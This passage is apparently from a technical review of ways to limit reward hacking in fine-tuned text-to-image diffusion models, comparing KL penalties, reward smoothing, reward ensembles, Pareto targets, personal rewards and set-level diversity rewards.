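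The method also assumes that a high-scoring picture lies close to each kind of picture the base model makes. This assumption is plausible for changes of style but less so for changes in the number or position of objects. The guidance did little to improve how well pictures matched the prompt.

### A different way to optimise under the penalty

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, keep the KL penalty but change how the generator learns. A soft Q-function estimates, for any step of noise removal, the reward of the finished picture minus the penalties still to come. Earlier methods trained a separate network to make such estimates, which is often unstable, or relied on noisy sampling. Kang and colleagues avoid both:

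1. They take a partly denoised picture from a store of earlier ones.
2. The generator removes noise for one step.
3. A consistency model, which can jump from a noisy picture straight to a clean one, predicts the finished picture.
4. The reward model scores the prediction, and the gradient flows back through that one generator step.

The loss for a picture with t steps to go is:

loss = −γ^(t−1) × r(predicted picture) + α × KL(step)

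Here α is the penalty weight, and γ is a constant below 1 that reduces the influence of early steps, where the prediction is least reliable. With γ at 0.9, the reward counts fully at the last step but only 14% as much with 20 steps to go. When the researchers set γ to 1, the generator eventually reached a higher aesthetic score, but its pictures matched their prompts less well and became less varied.

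One test allowed only a limited number of queries to LAION-Aesthetics and trained the generator on a substitute reward model fitted to the scores it returned. All three methods in the table include a KL penalty. SEIKO is an earlier gradient method. Variety is the average dissimilarity between pairs of pictures.

| Method | LAION-Aesthetics | ImageReward | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| reinforcement learning | 6.63 | −1.35 | 0.44 |
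| SEIKO | 7.80 | −1.69 | 0.24 |
| soft Q-function | 7.87 | 1.14 | 0.53 |

SEIKO and the soft Q-function method reached almost the same aesthetic score, but SEIKO's pictures scored far lower on ImageReward and were less than half as varied. The damage at a given score therefore depends on the optimisation method as well as the reward. This is more hopeful than the language-model experiments in which a KL penalty only had the same effect as stopping training earlier.

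These comparisons rely on automatic scorers, so they don't show which pictures people would prefer. The method also doesn't correct LAION-Aesthetics. A generator that scores 7.87 has presumably moved towards the kinds of pictures that model scores highly, including conventionally realistic ones.

### Smoothing the reward

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, compare reward hacking to adversarial attacks, in which a change too small for people to notice makes a classifier give the wrong answer. A generator can raise its score in a similar way if the reward changes sharply with tiny changes in the picture. They therefore train on the lowest score in a small neighbourhood of each picture, which they approximate with one step against the gradient:

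smoothed reward ≈ r(x − ρ × gradient / length of gradient)

The constant ρ sets the size of the step. Suppose one picture's score falls from 2.0 to 0.8 after such a step, while another's falls from 1.6 to 1.5. Ordinary training favours the first picture, but smoothed training favours the second.

Each training update has four stages:

1. The generator makes a picture, and the reward model scores it.
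2. The method changes the picture slightly in the direction that lowers the score fastest.
3. It also changes the generator's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the score fastest.
4. It computes the reward's gradient with both changes in place, then uses that gradient to update the original weights.

Kim and Sim's repair doesn't require retraining the reward model. They first tested their explanation by tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 and measuring sharpness as how far the HPSv2 score dropped after a small step. When the drop was larger, the pictures scored lower on PickScore (a correlation of −0.80) and ImageReward (−0.67). All of these measures can change during training, so the correlations don't show that sharpness caused the decline.

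Their training runs are better evidence because they compare the same method with and without smoothing. The table shows results for ReFL with HPSv2 as the training reward.

| Generator | Training | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | none | 28.92 | 22.56 | 0.921 |
| SDXL | ReFL | 31.21 | 22.66 | 1.039 |
| SDXL | ReFL with smoothing | 32.66 | 23.08 | 1.111 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | none | 30.48 | 22.40 | 1.123 |
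| Stable Diffusion 3 | ReFL | 31.22 | 22.37 | 1.151 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | ReFL with smoothing | 31.43 | 22.41 | 1.168 |

Smoothing raised the training reward and both held-out scores, whereas a KL penalty usually limits the training reward. The gains on Stable Diffusion 3 were small. Smoothing doesn't seem to work just by keeping the generator near the base model. It brought ReFL's pictures closer to the base model's, with an FID of 49 instead of 76. With DRTune, another gradient method, the distance rose slightly, from 89 to 93, but the preference scores still improved.

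Seventeen people also compared pictures. Kim and Sim treat their answers as supporting evidence and say the study was too small for definitive conclusions.

Smoothing addresses narrow errors that depend on tiny changes in a picture, but it would not weaken a broad bias, such as a steady preference for vivid colour or attractive faces. If the score rises steadily with saturation, for example, the step against the gradient lowers every picture's score by the same amount, and subtracting a constant from a reward doesn't affect training.

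### Averaging several rewards

Averaging reward models can remove a broad bias if the models disagree about it. Suppose reward A adds 1 point for vivid colour and reward B subtracts 0.8, while both favour attractive faces, by 1 point and 0.8 points. If 10% of the base model's pictures have each feature, the KL-penalised optimum with a weight of 0.2 gives these shares:

| Training reward | Vivid colour | Attractive faces |
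|---|---|---|
| A alone | 94% | 94% |
| B alone | 0.2% | 86% |
| average of A and B | 15% | 91% |

The average has a bias of 0.1 points towards vivid colour and 0.9 points towards attractive faces. Adding more rewards with the same bias towards attractive faces wouldn't reduce that bias in the average.

*Follow-Your-Preference* tests a similar idea by combining its nine reward models. For each preference pair, the researchers chose the candidates with the best and worst average rank across the models, rather than relying on one model's scores. Using ranks keeps a reward model with a wide range of scores from dominating. The table gives GPT-4's scores out of 100 on two sets of test pictures, BrushBench and EditBench.

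| Reward used to choose pairs | BrushNet, BrushBench | BrushNet, EditBench | FLUX.1 Fill, BrushBench | FLUX.1 Fill, EditBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (base model) | 79.4 | 57.0 | 83.9 | 67.0 |
| HPSv2 | 79.9 | 57.7 | 84.7 | 68.2 |
| PickScore | 82.7 | 59.6 | 84.2 | 67.1 |
| all nine | 82.2 | 59.0 | 84.6 | 67.5 |

The ensemble never came first, but it avoided the worst result on both generators. This helps a developer who doesn't know in advance which reward suits a generator. Its pictures fell between those of HPSv2 and PickScore in brightness, composition and colour. On BrushNet, GPT-4 graded the ensemble's colour at 78.5, much closer to HPSv2's 81.3 than to PickScore's 70.6, perhaps because more of the nine models score vivid colour highly, as HPSv2 does.

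Thirty volunteers compared pictures from further-tuned versions of the ensemble generators with those from the base models and other inpainting systems. They preferred the ensemble version of FLUX.1 Fill to its base model in 45% of comparisons and called 40% ties. They didn't compare the ensemble with generators tuned on a single reward, so only the automatic scores support the claim that averaging helped.

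*Follow-Your-Preference++* concludes that reward hacking still affects the ensemble of reward models. Its researchers therefore replaced average rank with the share of other candidates that a picture beats, averaged over the reward models. They also trained the generator to match the gap between two pictures' shares instead of always widening the gap between the pictures. The score GPT-4 gave on BrushBench rose from 87.6 to 88.5 for FLUX.1 Fill and from 83.1 to 83.7 for BrushNet. However, the researchers noticed that this version amplified biases the reward models shared, so they gave more weight to CLIP and another general image–text model to offset those biases.

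An added reward helps more when it measures something the others miss. Hong and colleagues found that combining existing rewards only partly prevented reward hacking, while their artefact reward made pictures more realistic. The Arena veto on garbled lettering follows the same principle.

### Separate targets for each prompt

Pareto-guided optimal transport, a method from Ba and colleagues, combines rewards without averaging them. Before training, the generator makes 50 pictures for each prompt, and four reward models score them. The method keeps the pictures on the Pareto frontier. A picture is on the frontier if no other picture scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. During training, the method pairs the scores of weaker pictures with scores on the frontier so that the total squared distance between them is as small as possible, then adjusts the generator to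 reduce that distance.

The squared distance matters more than the paper's argument about a global target. Maximising a reward pushes equally hard at every score, but with a squared distance the push weakens as a picture approaches its target, which works like a separate early-stopping rule for each prompt. A picture 0.4 points short of its target gets four times the push of one 0.1 points short.

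GPT-4o also inspects the pictures at intervals for early signs of collapse. If it finds any, the method drops the reward responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint. GPT-4o agreed with human experts on 90.5% of 200 test cases. In the main experiment, the method dropped CLIP and HPS and kept two scorers from Ba and colleagues' earlier work, one for prompt match (ICT) and one for appearance (HP). A final stage used the best pictures from current training as new targets. These targets can rise with the scores, so they provide less protection if the remaining rewards are wrong.

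With the fixed targets alone, the tuned model's picture beat the base model's on both remaining rewards for 34% of prompts. Adding the GPT-4o check raised this to 39%, and the final stage raised it to 48%. This suggests that the dropped rewards were part of the problem, but the comparison used the same two rewards as the training.

Ten people also judged prompt match and visual appeal on 300 prompts. The new generator won 76% of comparisons with its base model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, and 80% with a generator trained on a weighted sum of all four rewards. It won only 61% against a generator trained on HP alone. Much of the improvement may therefore come from using a better reward for appearance rather than from the Pareto targets. Any bias that HP, ICT and the ten judges share would remain, and the study wouldn't reveal it.

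### Asking raters about separate qualities

Another repair is to change what raters record. A single overall choice doesn't show why the well-drawn cat with elf ears beat the blurred one with horns. MPS, the reward model trained on four separate ratings, scores appearance and prompt match separately. If the elf-eared cat leads by 2 points on appearance and trails by 1.5 on prompt match, it wins by 0.25 with equal weights of 0.5. It loses by 0.1 if the developer changes the weights to 0.4 for appearance and 0.6 for prompt match, which doesn't require new labels.

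Training with a separate check for requested content corrects a mismatch between the raters' priorities and the developer's. The Arena experiments provide some support for this, since generators trained with such a check did better than their base models on the live leaderboard.

However, asking people narrower questions won't necessarily keep attractiveness out of their answers. Participants in the study by Mannering and colleagues favoured attractive faces even when asked only about fidelity and quality. The researchers corrected the scores for attractiveness, but nobody has yet tuned a generator on the corrected scores.

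### Personal rewards

Fitting a separate reward to each user, as *Personalize at Test Time* does, addresses the error from pooling raters who disagree. The 40% who like muted pictures no longer have to accept the vivid ones the majority prefers.

Learning individual preferences is difficult because each person must supply a lot of data. Suppose someone chooses the more vivid of two otherwise identical pictures 73% of the time. About 35 comparisons would give an 80% chance of distinguishing this preference from indifference at the 5% significance level. Real pairs differ in many ways at once, so learning several preferences would take many more comparisons. *Personalize at Test Time* covers only the most active users.

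Personal rewards also do little to correct faults that nearly everyone overlooks or biases that nearly everyone shares. If most users choose attractive faces, most of their personal rewards will favour such faces too. A developer who only wants to satisfy each user may not consider this an error, but one who also cares about the effect on other people may.

### Scoring a whole set of pictures

Rewards for whole sets of pictures can penalise a generator for making the same good picture every time. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) starts with a list of categories that the set should cover, takes the highest score any picture in the set gets for each category, and adds up these scores.

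Suppose the prompt is "a doctor" and the categories are men and women. If every picture clearly shows a man, the best scores might be 0.9 for men and 0.1 for women, a total of 1.0. Replacing one picture with a clear portrait of a woman raises the total to 1.8. A second picture of a woman adds nothing unless it scores higher than the first, so the reward encourages the generator to include both groups but not to show them equally often. It also doesn't help groups that aren't among the categories.

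*T-DIG* also trains a language model to write sets of prompts, using its measure of variety in a named attribute as a reward. Every picture in a set starts from the same noise, so the differences come from the prompts. To discourage variety that doesn't fit the request, the method subtracts a penalty when a picture's VQAScore falls below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.8 and one of eight pictures scores 0.6 while the rest pass, the average penalty is 0.2/8, or 0.025.

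*Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) measures how closely each picture resembles the others made for the same prompt and adjusts the reward so that pictures in a crowded group count for less. This doesn't require named categories. It too trains a language model to rewrite prompts and leaves the image generator unchanged, so any fault already in the generator's weights stays there.

Set-level rewards address the loss of variety that comes from maximising a score, but they don't correct the score of any single picture. A set of portraits can vary in pose, gender and setting while every picture is oversaturated. Set-level rewards also seem to work better alongside other rewards. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues' reward for even skin tones lowered both of their other scores when used alone, but not when combined with the other two rewards.
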